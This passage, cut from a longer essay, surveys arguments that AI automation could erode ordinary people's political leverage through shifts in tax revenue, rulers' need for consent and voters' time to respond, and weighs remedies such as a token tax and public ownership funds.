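Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent, 33 percent when the share is 40 percent, and less than 10 percent when it is 10 percent. If the labor share kept falling, a government that now collects a third of GDP would eventually have to tax something other than labor.

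Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to turn to AI profits for revenue, which would make it more like a rentier state. Small taxpayers would then lose the leverage Levi described, because a government that collected most of its money from a few companies would not need millions of people to pay willingly.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for this change in tax statistics. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The measure can mislead, though, since Ireland already relies heavily on company taxes without any obvious loss of political voice.

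Under Bates and Lien's theory, how much influence AI companies gained would depend on whether they could leave. Von Knebel considers whether AI wealth, like oil, will be hard to move. If so, its owners would have more to fear from voters and more reason to oppose democracy. Irwin and colleagues stress that multinational technology companies avoid taxes by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Both can be true, because companies can move profits abroad even when they can't easily move data centers. A country with many data centers could tax the buildings, chips or electricity, while a country that only used AI would have to bargain with companies abroad.

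### Would rulers still need consent?

Some critics doubt that machines could free rulers from needing their people's consent. The United States defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, then fought insurgents for years. The US Army's 2006 manual on such wars mentions 20 to 25 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants as a common recommendation, which means at least a million for a country of 50 million. Robots might replace those troops, but they wouldn't make people accept the government. People who reject it can hide fighters, cut power lines and refuse to cooperate with officials. A ruler can face the same problem from protesters in his own capital.

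Rulers' need for consent depends on what they want from a territory. A government funded by income tax needs willing workers almost everywhere, while one funded by automated mines and data centers mainly needs to protect those places and the cables and roads that connect them. Insurgents could still attack the connections, so such a government would probably need some cooperation from people nearby.

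A government willing to expel or kill everyone nearby would not need even that. Past rulers had to find people to carry out such orders. Far too many succeeded, but the need still limited them, and autonomous weapons could remove that limit. The objection is therefore convincing for governments that want a functioning society, but much less so for the most ruthless.

### Could voters act in time?

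Voters could use their power to tax AI or limit its military use while politicians still need them. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. Many countries have also kept universal suffrage long after ending conscription, though they still needed people to work and pay taxes.

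Political parties might help protect voters whom AI had replaced. At first these voters would probably support several parties, so no party would gain much by excluding them. If they later united behind a party that promised to redistribute the income from AI, its opponents would have a motive to exclude them, as French conservatives had in 1850.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition between countries would make it hard for voters to slow the change. A country that gave up some of AI's benefits to preserve its citizens' influence would become poorer and weaker than countries that did not. The strongest economies might then be those where ordinary people had the least power.

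Drago and Laine want at least several years in which people and AI work together, because they fear that a society automated within one election cycle would have no time to respond. In April 2025, they estimated that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability, assuming that the length of tasks it could complete kept doubling every seven months. METR, the research organization that measured that trend, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 had been 89 days. Success at software tasks doesn't mean that AI can replace most workers, but voters may have less time to respond than Drago and Laine assumed.

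Replacement might also stay partial for a long time. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace soldiers entirely in the near term, and many parents would prefer a human teacher even if software taught better. Drago and Laine answer that wanting a teacher is not enough if nobody has a reason to fund the school. That assumes parents would have neither money nor effective votes, which is the conclusion they are arguing for. Still, the coalfield example suggests that a society can keep needing some people while most people lose their leverage.

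### Taxes, payments and shares

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. AI companies bill customers by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word, and they would owe the government a percentage of what they bill. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

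The tax would apply only to services sold to final consumers, not to AI that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its accountants with AI might therefore pay none of it, even though such replacements reduce revenue from taxes on work.

More importantly, the tax would raise money without making the government need anyone. If the government pays a citizen 100 and collects 10 in token taxes when she spends it, she still costs it 90. Kulveit and colleagues support higher taxes on AI revenue but consider them a stopgap. They warn that living on state payments makes people more dependent on the state and gives it leverage over them.

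American pensioners are a partial counterexample, because Social Security helped make them politically active. So payments can strengthen political voice, at least while recipients' votes still decide who governs.

Drago and Laine would rather have people own AI systems that work for them and earn them an income. They also suggest that a public fund could hold shares in highly automated companies and pay citizens a fixed part of the returns. A government could cut the fund's payments, much as it could cut a pension. Property that people hold themselves is usually harder to take away, though the Chinese Communists took it from the peasants in the 1950s.

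Broad ownership would not replace the leverage of a strike, because a small shareholder can't shut down a data center by selling her shares. But broad ownership could protect democracy by giving the rich less reason to fear it. In the revolt example, if each poor person owned 0.8 instead of 0.2, democracy would cost a rich person 3.2 instead of 12.8.

But owning wealth may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.
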